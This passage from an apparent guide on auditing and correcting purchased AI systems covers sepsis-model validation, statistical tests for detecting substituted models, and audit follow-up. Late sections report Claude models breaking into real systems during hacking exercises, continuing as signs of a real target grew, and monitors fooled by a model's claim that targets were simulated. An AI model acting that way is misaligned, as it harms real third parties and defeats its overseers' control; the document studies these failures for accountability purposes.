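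Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital with records of which patients developed sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

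*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model therefore performed as Epic claimed at the best site, but slightly worse than chance at the worst.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some causes. One is that Epic used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. Another is that Epic evaluated the model against labels that didn't follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

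Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each site's data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model raised the alerts while the old one ran silently, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new model's results were roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

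The researchers also chose an alert threshold for each site at which the new model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Share of alerted patients who got sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
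| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but alerts were more reliable at Emory and in Oregon, partly because MetroHealth had fewer sepsis cases to find. False alarms are common when a condition is rare. Of every 1,000 visits in the Michigan test, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model caught 25 of them. It also raised alerts for 17% of the other 959, or about 163. So only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, were correct.

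The thresholds differed so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's setting. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases there.

The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores for such patients, so the researchers excluded them. If the model gave none of them a useful warning, it caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients instead of 60%. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without help, since it appeared so early, but a buyer should always ask which patients an accuracy figure leaves out.

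Using a system can also distort the records that a buyer tests it against. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. The alert could then look correct even if the patient never had sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model came into use, which is reassuring. The city would face the same risk if it tested its system against everyday decisions by caseworkers who had seen the system's recommendation, so its tests use caseworkers who haven't.

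Outside testing probably helped improve Epic's product, since the second version addressed weaknesses that researchers had criticised in the first. But the testing didn't make hospitals upgrade. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 still used the old one.

Many hospitals don't test all their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals with such models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy in 2024, up from 62.6% a year earlier. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Only 58.1% monitored their models after putting them into use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 but reported no new testing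 rates.

These figures are probably too high, because hospitals report their own testing and a quick look at a dashboard might count. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, researchers found that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing need similar skills. So the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures are less likely to check them.

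### Detecting an unannounced change of model

An accuracy test applies only to the version the buyer tested. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes, but the buyer can also check for them itself.

This is easy if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. The city can resubmit some old claims and see whether any answers differ. Language models are harder to check because they usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if nobody has changed anything. The buyer has to compare two whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a method that a buyer could use as follows:

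1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that resemble real use. The researchers often used 25.
2. Send each prompt about ten times, always with the same settings, and save the answers.
3. Do the same at a later date.
4. Measure how similar the answers to each prompt are within the old set, within the new set, and between the two sets.
5. Combine these similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
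6. Mix the old and new answers together, divide them at random into two sets and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this about 1,000 times. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the system's behaviour has changed.

The MMD is the average similarity between two old answers, plus the average similarity between two new answers, minus twice the average similarity between an old answer and a new one:

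MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two old answers to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two new ones, *k* is the similarity score and E is the average. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result, which some papers call the squared MMD, is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues scored similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests AI agents by the tools they choose, uses a simpler score for choices from a fixed list, giving 1 if two choices match and 0 if they don't. This score would suit the city's system, which chooses between only two queues. Suppose the system marks a borderline claim as urgent 80% of the time in March and 60% in June. Two March answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two June answers with probability 0.6²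 + 0.4² = 0.52, and a March answer and a June answer with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically had about a three in four chance of detecting a real change. The changes included watermarking a model's text and "quantizing" the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money. The researchers then tested 31 paid interfaces (APIs) to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the versions Meta had published as the reference. Eleven gave significantly different answers, and some were as far from Meta's version as a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose interfaces all passed. The paper discloses this.)

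A change in behaviour isn't necessarily for the worse. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and differences in accuracy. The city should therefore respond to an alarm by repeating its accuracy test, for which it already has the caseworkers' answers. It should also expect some false alarms. Even if the vendor changed nothing, a weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three a year, and one at the 1% level would produce about one every two years.

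### Substituted models

A company that sells access to a model can cut its costs by secretly using a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, which people often use because the original company charges too much or doesn't serve their country. It identified 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 interfaces from three of them. Eleven of the interfaces failed a "fingerprint" check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On medical exam questions, one of Google's Gemini models got about 84% right through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers.

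Ordinary vendors may be much more honest than these three resellers. But the city doesn't know where its vendor buys access to a model, and the vendor may not have checked its own supplier either.

A substitute model is harder to detect when the provider uses it for only some requests or when it closely resembles the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD test had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantized versions of smaller models. Its results also suggest that the test can wrongly flag a reputable provider for running the original model on different software.

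In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies raised the MMD test's alarm threshold until it no longer flagged the settings that honest providers use, including the hidden instructions that some add to every request. With 200 requests, the test then had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model.

Their own method first adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch of answers, as a provider's settings tend to do. It then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with 10% answered by a substitute model, it detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. In one setting, it never detected an earlier release of the same model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on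 each of 26 interfaces that served the advertised model. The method requires a copy of the advertised model, so a buyer can't use it to check a model whose developer keeps it private.

The city mainly needs to know whether the system still behaves as it did when caseworkers tested it, not which model it is getting. Comparing the same product at two dates is better suited to this, because an honest provider's usual settings affect both sets of answers. The test may raise an alarm if the provider changes its hidden instructions but not the model, but the city would want to know about that too. The comparison would not detect a substitution that began before the first date, though the accuracy test would at least have measured the substitute.

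Researchers have also made these tests cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some interfaces report for each word. Its method requests a single token of output and can detect as little as one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many interfaces don't report probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the output. It chooses prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which answer it gives. The researchers tried this on 131 interfaces.

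A provider that recognises test questions can give them special treatment. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) mentions this evasion in its review of earlier work. The city should so mix its test claims with real ones and avoid sending them all at the same hour every Monday.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly if the sample is small. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes tests that reverse the burden of proof. The buyer decides how large a difference it can tolerate, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and looks for evidence against this. If it has too few answers, it has to conclude that it can't tell whether the difference is tolerable.

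### Watching what happens to people

The city can also learn from complaints, staff overrides, appeals and differences between groups. Each of these can miss serious problems.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooling reports can help identify a fault that each hospital has seen only once. But complaints have the same weakness here as under New York's hiring law, because a family whose urgent claim is in the slow queue knows only that it is waiting. People with a charity to help them will probably complain more than people without one, and a fall in complaints may mean people have given up. The city could contact a random sample of waiting claimants and ask whether their situation is urgent.

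Overrides show where caseworkers disagree with the system. A low override rate could mean either that the system is very accurate or that caseworkers accept whatever it recommends. Caseworkers also can't override a recommendation they haven't looked at, and a claim in the slow queue can go unread for six weeks.

The city's weekly check of 50 slow-queue claims helps less than it might seem. Suppose the system misplaces 5% of urgent claims, five times the city's limit. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are urgent, and five of these join the 900 non-urgent ones in the slow queue. A caseworker who rereads 50 claims a week for four weeks then has about a one in three chance of finding no urgent claims at all:

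(1 − 5/905)^200 ≈ 0.33

Appeals usually give better evidence about individual cases, because someone has to examine each one and give reasons. But people who appeal aren't typical, so the share of appeals the city loses can't be used to estimate its overall error rate. Appeals also take months. Claimants can normally appeal only against a decision, and putting a claim in the slow queue may not count as one.

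To look for differences between groups, the city should compare the share of each group's urgent claims that end up in the slow queue. Comparing how often the system marks each group's claims as urgent could mislead, because some groups may have more urgent needs. The city may not know which group a claimant belongs to, and figures for small groups are very uncertain.

Errors are harder to notice when staff and the system both make them. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the sepsis model was disproportionately inaccurate for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they could count only the sepsis cases that clinicians treated. If clinicians missed sepsis more often in one group, the data would list the missed patients as not having sepsis, and a model that also missed them would appear to be right. Similarly, caseworkers could underestimate the urgency of a certain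 kind of claim and then mark the system correct for doing the same.

The city still needs to check random samples of urgent claims, because the other methods mostly depend on somebody noticing a mistake.

### What a buyer can't establish from outside

Some important questions remain open however carefully the city tests the system.

| Question | What the city can observe | What would help to answer it |
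|---|---|---|
| What data did the vendor train the system on? | Patterns of errors, such as poor results on handwritten claims | The vendor's records, or a checker with access to them |
| Does the vendor keep claimants' data secure? | Very little until a breach becomes known | An audit of the vendor's security controls |
| How often does the system make very rare mistakes? | No mistakes in a sample of a few hundred claims | Many more cases, perhaps from several customers |
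| Why did the system's behaviour change? | The change, and roughly when it happened | The vendor's record of updates |
| Is the vendor using the model it advertises? | Answers that look more or less like that model's | Records from the vendor and its supplier |

Rare mistakes are difficult to measure. By the rule of three, the city would need to check about 30,000 urgent claims and find none misplaced to support the conclusion that the system misplaces at most one in 10,000. If the city receives 10,000 urgent claims a year, this would take three years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

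Zhang and colleagues say that different answers show only that a reseller's interface doesn't match the official one. They call evidence "consistent with" substitution only when the answers match those of a specific other model, and they add that even this doesn't prove which model the reseller used or that it meant to deceive anyone. They also note that an interface that passes their checks now could fail them later.

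The city can be equally careful in a notice to the public:

> From January to June, we checked 473 urgent claims and found that the system had wrongly put one of them in the slow queue. This supports our limit of 1%. Our check could easily have missed a much rarer problem, such as one affecting one urgent claim in 1,000. We do not know what data the vendor used to train the system, because it declined to tell us when we asked in March. We have not inspected the vendor's security. If your claim is urgent and you have not heard from us within two days, you can call us and a caseworker will read it that day.

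The sentence about security could easily have been misleading. The city could have written "We have no evidence of security problems," which would also be true, but only because the city hasn't looked. Mentioning the vendor's security certificate would be fine if the city also explained what the certificate covers. The last sentence is the most useful to claimants because it tells them what to do if the system has made a mistake.

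A regulator needs more detail, so the city should tell it how staff chose the sample, which version they tested, and exactly what the vendor refused to provide. The city should also say who could obtain the missing evidence. The authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, for instance, will be able to demand a high-risk system's technical documentation from the vendor, including material a customer has asked for without success. If the city reports only that "some information was unavailable", the regulator won't know what to demand.

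### When to restrict or withdraw the system

Before staff come to depend on the system, the city should decide what would make it stop using the system. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models silently for a while, so that alerts couldn't influence the results, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. A city that no longer has enough caseworkers to sort claims by hand will also find it hard to switch its system off.

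Suppose the city checks 300 urgent claims every quarter. It could adopt these rules:

| Urgent claims in the slow queue | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good evidence that the system meets the 1% limit | Continue |
| 1 to 3 | The sample can't settle the matter | Check more claims |
| 4 to 6 | Still unsettled, but more worrying | Check more claims; meanwhile, have a caseworker read every claim within a few days |
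| 7 or more | Good evidence that the system breaks the limit | Suspend the system |

A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would make seven or more errors in only about 3% of such samples. The city would need strong evidence to accuse the vendor of breaking the contract, but it can reasonably restrict the system on weaker evidence than this, because families with misplaced claims are waiting while it gathers more. A good system wouldn't often trigger the rule for restricting use. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would make four or more errors in about 7% of quarters.

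Some problems justify action however few claims have been misplaced. Even one may be enough if its cause is likely to recur. For example, if the system sends a claim to the slow queue because the address is a homeless shelter, caseworkers should immediately take over all claims from shelters. If the system's behaviour changes and the vendor can't explain why, the city should have caseworkers sort the claims until the new version passes the accuracy test. If one group's claims fare much worse, the city can remove them from the system, as long as they don't then wait longer than other claims.

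The city may also have to withdraw a system that has no known faults. If the vendor stops supplying logs or refuses to explain a serious incident, the city can no longer justify the system's decisions to claimants. A better product can also be a good reason to withdraw the old one. Hospitals that still use Epic's first sepsis model should at least compare it with the second on their own patients.

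Withdrawing the system can also do harm, so the city needs to know how well caseworkers do without it. If they misplace 3% of urgent claims and the system misplaces 2%, the system exceeds the city's limit, but removing it would put more families in the wrong queue. The city could keep it for a fixed period with extra human checks, and publish both error rates and the date when the head of benefits will decide whether to replace it.

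## Turning findings into changed policies and controls

Taking a faulty system out of use protects people from the fault but doesn't remove it. Suppose a caseworker discovers that a family facing eviction has spent 19 days in the slow queue because the system ignored an attached letter from their landlord giving the eviction date. Moving the claim to the front helps this family, but the next family that attaches a letter will have the same problem. Auditors would call the fault a finding, meaning a recorded failure to meet a criterion or a weakness that could lead to one. A corrective action is a change that removes the cause of a finding.

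### From a finding to a fix

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the certificates that vendors show to buyers, sets out how an organisation should handle findings. As a management standard, it requires organisations to set objectives, measure results and correct failures, but it does not specify how accurate a system has to be. A city could probably conform whether it tolerated errors in 1% or 5% of urgent claims, provided it could justify the limit and acted when errors exceeded it.

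| Step | What the city does about the ignored letter | Related clause of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | Notes what happened, when, and in which version | Monitoring (9.1) and internal audit (9.2) |
| Rate it | Classes it as severe | Corrective action (10.2), which should be in proportion to the effects |
| Contain the harm | Has caseworkers read every claim with an attachment | Corrective action (10.2) |
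| Find the cause | Asks why the system ignored the letter and why nobody noticed | Corrective action (10.2), including a search for similar faults |
| Assign an owner | Names the employee who must get it fixed | Roles and responsibilities (5.3) |
| Change the control or policy | Requires a test before each update | Corrective action (10.2) |
| Test again | Checks new claims with attachments | Corrective action (10.2), including a review of whether it worked |
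| Report to management | Tells senior officials what failed and what the fix needs | Management review (9.3) |
| Revise what is checked next | Adds attachments to the quarterly sample | Planning of internal audits (9.2) |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. If families are waiting, the city should contain the harm before it finishes the paperwork.

The record should separate what the city saw from what it thinks went wrong. "Since the update of 6 July, nine of 60 urgent claims with attached letters have gone to the slow queue" is an observation, and it will still be true if the city's theory that the system can't read letters turns out to be wrong.

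The first explanation for an incident is often wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the outside partner that built the exercises had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the exercises, changing the evidence about whether the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. In September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A company that accepted the first explanation might have closed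 the internet connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

A finding's rating determines how fast the city has to act. The rating should depend on how badly the fault could hurt people, how many it could affect and whether the city could undo the harm. The person who has to fix the fault shouldn't set the rating alone, because a low rating means less work for them.

Dismissed warnings should be checked too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The city could have someone else recheck a sample of the warnings its staff dismissed.

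To find the cause, the city has to keep asking questions after the first answer. Suppose the vendor's July update stopped the system from reading a common type of file. The city should then ask how the update reached claimants. The city's approval form may have included a question about whether the vendor had tested the update, while nobody at the city had to test it. The finding then has two causes. If the vendor repairs its code but the city doesn't change the form, the next bad update will get through the same way.

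Each cause needs an owner with enough authority and money to deal with it. The head of benefits could own the finding as a whole, and the IT manager could own the approval rule. An independent checker shouldn't own either, because it would later have to judge its own work.

Software that blocks an update until someone has entered the test results is more reliable than an email reminding staff to test updates. The email would be the easiest change, but it would work only while staff remembered it. Anthropic made both kinds of change. It had told its models that they had no internet access, which was false in these exercises, and now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet," which relies on the model to obey it. It also built a monitor that can work even if the model disobeys. The monitor blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts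 a person.

### When only the vendor can make the fix

The city can't repair the vendor's code, and the vendor may be in no hurry to do so. The finding should stay in the city's register with a city employee as its owner, because the city answers to claimants regardless of who wrote the code. The city can reasonably mark the finding "waiting for the vendor", but shouldn't count it as closed.

In the meantime, caseworkers can keep handling all claims with attachments. The city should send the vendor enough information to reproduce the fault, such as the version number and 20 of the affected claims with personal details removed. It should hold back other claims for the re-test, set a date for an answer, and decide what to do if the vendor misses it. Depending on the contract, the city might withhold payment or end the agreement. If the contract allows neither, it can still warn other customers,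 complain to a regulator or stop using the system for these claims.

A permanent workaround can be a proper corrective action. If caseworkers always sort the claims that have attachments, families are protected even if the vendor never repairs the software. But the work takes staff time, and the city should include that cost when it decides whether to renew the contract.

The vendor might also say it has fixed the fault but refuse to explain the cause. The city can then test whether the system handles new claims correctly, but it can't judge whether the fault is likely to return. It should therefore repeat the test sooner than usual.

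Contracts often don't make clear who has to fix which problems. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), some vendors had tried to pass all responsibility for complying with data protection law to the recruiters who used their tools. The contracts were usually vague, and some seemed deliberately so. The ICO recommended that contracts state each side's legal role, and that recruiters periodically check whether vendors follow their instructions.

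Anthropic faced a similar problem after its July incidents, because the faulty exercises belonged to its partner. It paused outside cyber security tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that runs them with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed off. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, since a model that can't solve it may look for a way out of the environment. The tests resumed under these practices. Anthropic had unusual bargaining power, because the testers needed its models.

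### Testing the fix

A re-test has to be large enough that a useless fix would probably fail it. Nine misplaced claims out of 60 is an error rate of 15%. If the vendor's repair did nothing, a re-test of ten new claims would have about a one in five chance of finding no errors, because 0.85^10 is about 0.20. To support the conclusion that the error rate for claims with attachments is within its usual 1% limit, the city would again need 299 of those claims without an error.

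McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, argue that an organisation can turn every AI incident into a new test to run on future systems. They also want to keep test data away from the engineers who build the system, because engineers can tune a system to the data without training on it, by comparing the scores of several versions. Their examples are two invented companies, so the paper shows why the approach should work but not how often it does.

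Besides re-testing with new claims, the city should rerun the claims that went wrong after every update, because the same fault may come back.

Anthropic applied a similar rule to its training environments in the spring. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A flagged environment could return to training only after somebody had fixed it and it had passed a new review.

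### The findings register

The city keeps a register that lists each finding with its rating, owner, deadline, corrective action and re-test result. Suppose the register has 40 findings after a year and staff have closed 34 of them. The head of benefits could tell the council that the city has dealt with 85% of its findings. An internal auditor then picks 20 of the 34 at random and re-tests the fixes, and five fail.

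| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported closure | 34 / 40 | 85% |
| Closure after reopening the five failures | 29 / 40 | 72.5% |
| Estimated effective closure | 34 × (15 / 20) / 40 | about 64% |
| Fixes that have passed a re-test | 15 / 40 | 37.5% |

The 64% estimate rests on the assumption that the 14 untested fixes fail as often as the tested ones. This is reasonable because the auditor randomly chose which fixes to re-test. If the owners had chosen, they would probably have picked the fixes they trusted.

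A sample of 20 leaves some uncertainty about how many of the 34 fixes were faulty. If 13 were faulty, the auditor would find five or fewer failures about 6% of the time. With 14, the chance falls to about 3%. By the 5% convention used earlier, at least five fixes are faulty and up to 13 could plausibly be, so effective closure is probably between 53% and 73%.

A single percentage can also hide which findings remain open. Suppose eight of the 40 findings were severe, and five of those are among the six still open. The city has then closed 85% of all findings but only three of the eight severe ones. Findings the city has decided not to act on also need their own category, because accepting a small risk may be sensible but doesn't fix the problem.

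ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to review trends in failures, corrective actions and audit results at planned intervals. Some findings stay open because their owners can't spend money or stop an update, so the people in this review should be able to do both. They also shouldn't punish a department just for having many findings, because a department that looks harder will find more, and it may stop looking if it expects trouble for each one.

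The failed re-tests should influence what the auditor checks next. If four of the five failed fixes relied on staff training, the auditor should re-test every other fix that relied on it, including those in departments that seem to be doing well.

### A duty to answer

A city can keep its register private, and people outside can't normally make it respond to a finding. The Digital Services Act is stricter with very large platforms and search engines, which must be audited every year. If the audit opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific improvements. Holznagel notes that 19 companies published the first round of these audits at the end of 2024.

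The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. Under Article 37, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons and describe anything it has done instead. It must also send both reports to the regulators and publish them, though it may remove some confidential information. X (2025), for example, responded to an audit report of 1 September with an implementation report dated September 2025.

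The one-month deadline applies only to the plan, and the fix itself can take longer. This seems right, because a platform that had to finish the work in a month would have a reason to choose quick changes over good ones. But the plan shows only what the platform intends to do. Auditors can check whether the changes worked at the next audit, a year later.

This rule requires the company to justify itself and lets a regulator act on a poor answer, two parts of accountability that a voluntary report lacks. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, says audit findings can inform its supervision, although they are only one of its sources. New York's hiring law, by contrast, makes employers publish their impact ratios but doesn't make them explain a bad one.

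A company has to respond only to what its audit covers. X's auditor, BDO, didn't test ten requirements that the Commission was investigating, so X had no test results to respond to for those ten.

### Whether audits change what companies do

Companies often describe good procedures for acting on findings. *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), by the policy think tank CIPL, collects the practices of 20 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. CIPL chose organisations that had shown a commitment to accountability and relied on their documents and interviews with them. Such a study can give other companies ideas, but it can't show whether the practices reduce harm, which requires measuring the same outcome before and after a check.

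An early example involved software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study by Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' products on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. All three made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. Later that year, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies' products. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) describes this second test.

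| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions, and their error rates for this group fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The researchers had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't rule out that the whole industry was improving. But these two companies' high error rates suggest that the publicity contributed to the other three's improvement.

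The second test used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have improved more on pictures of this kind than on others. A lower error rate also doesn't settle whether anyone should use such software. Still, the results are good evidence that a public audit can improve a product, even when the auditors have no legal power over the company.

### The ICO's recruitment audits

The ICO audited recruitment tools as a regulator, although the companies took part voluntarily. The auditors found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others that guessed people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. Some vendors hadn't properly tested their tools' accuracy. The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest.

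A company that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it, and it isn't clear how many of these promises the ICO checked. In its outcomes report, the ICO said it followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks or failures to comply. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had followed up with "the organisations" and confirmed that they had implemented the recommended actions, but it also quoted one of the companies as saying it was still working on them. Perhaps the ICO confirmed the most serious actions and left the rest to the companies.

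The companies rated the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping to mitigate privacy risks and 9.7 for improving their understanding of those risks. These scores suggest that the companies learned something, but applicants whom a tool had wrongly rejected might have rated the audits differently.

In March 2026, the ICO followed this with a report on employers that use automated recruitment. The ICO's *Key findings* reach the same overall conclusion as in 2024, that more work is needed to respect people's rights. A few employers regularly checked their results for bias, but many hadn't fully assessed whether their processes were fair. Some seemed to think a person was making decisions that the software might have been making.

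This doesn't show that the 2024 audits failed, because they examined vendors and the later work examined employers. A vendor could have fixed its tool while its customers went on using it badly. The ICO also says the later work covered processes, not outcomes, so it doesn't show whether fewer applicants were being treated unfairly.

### A better report or a safer system

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports in spring 2026 and published two versions of each review. Comparing the versions shows which criticisms Anthropic could answer by revising its text.

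The March review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR received Anthropic's report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again. The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor issues that METR removed because of the revisions.

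METR rates each issue by how much it affects the report's argument. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a "significant" one creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a "critical" one would probably change the conclusion. METR found no critical issues. These ratings suit a review of a report, but the city couldn't use them to decide which claimants need help first.

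The removed issues were mostly about reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR replied that other stages of training could also produce them. Anthropic could resolve this criticism by improving its argument, without changing the model, which had already been in public use for weeks.

METR also recommended changes to how Anthropic controlled its models. It wanted Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of its own use of Claude Code, its coding tool, instead of 10%. It also suggested using several different AI models to look for dangerous incentives in training environments, with people checking their judgements, because a single model might miss something. In August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. It presented this as part of its response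 to the July incidents. METR's advice may also have contributed, but outsiders can't tell.

The May review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which was Anthropic's threshold. Five had initially given other answers, and one of those five never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up.

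METR called this misreporting a significant issue, but removed it from the second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also removed a minor issue about a missing word, "modest". The review therefore describes a report that Anthropic had not yet published.

The survey would have had a serious weakness even if it had been reported correctly, because its lowest option was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Rewriting the report can't fix that. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

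The corrections were still useful, because a board learns more from "one employee did not answer" than from "none of the participants believed", and might commission a better survey as a result. But a reader who measured progress by the number of issues removed would overestimate how much safer Anthropic had become.

Publishing both versions makes that mistake easier to avoid. METR (2026) advises readers to use the first version of the March review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it, and gives the same advice about the May review. A findings register should also keep the original wording, so that outsiders can see what the checker found before anyone responded. Anthropic could have vetoed either review. METR said it wanted to end such vetoes, but Anthropic still had one over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October.

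### The search that Anthropic had to widen

Anthropic's investigation of its hacking exercises is better evidence that an outside check can change what a company does. The company had found the three July incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it discovered a set the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

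Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and did so because it had to assemble a complete set of records for somebody else. It might have found the incident anyway, and this is one case, described by the company itself. But it seems plausible that people check their records more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

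The wider search also has a weakness, because it relied on Claude to judge the flagged transcripts. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The monitors had accepted the model's reasoning that its targets were simulated. The September search did find this incident again, but if one transcript can mislead a monitor, others might too. METR should be able to check for such cases, because its agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

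To test whether the models' behaviour had improved, Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area and recorded how often each model took severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, but it suspects changes in training explain the improvement.

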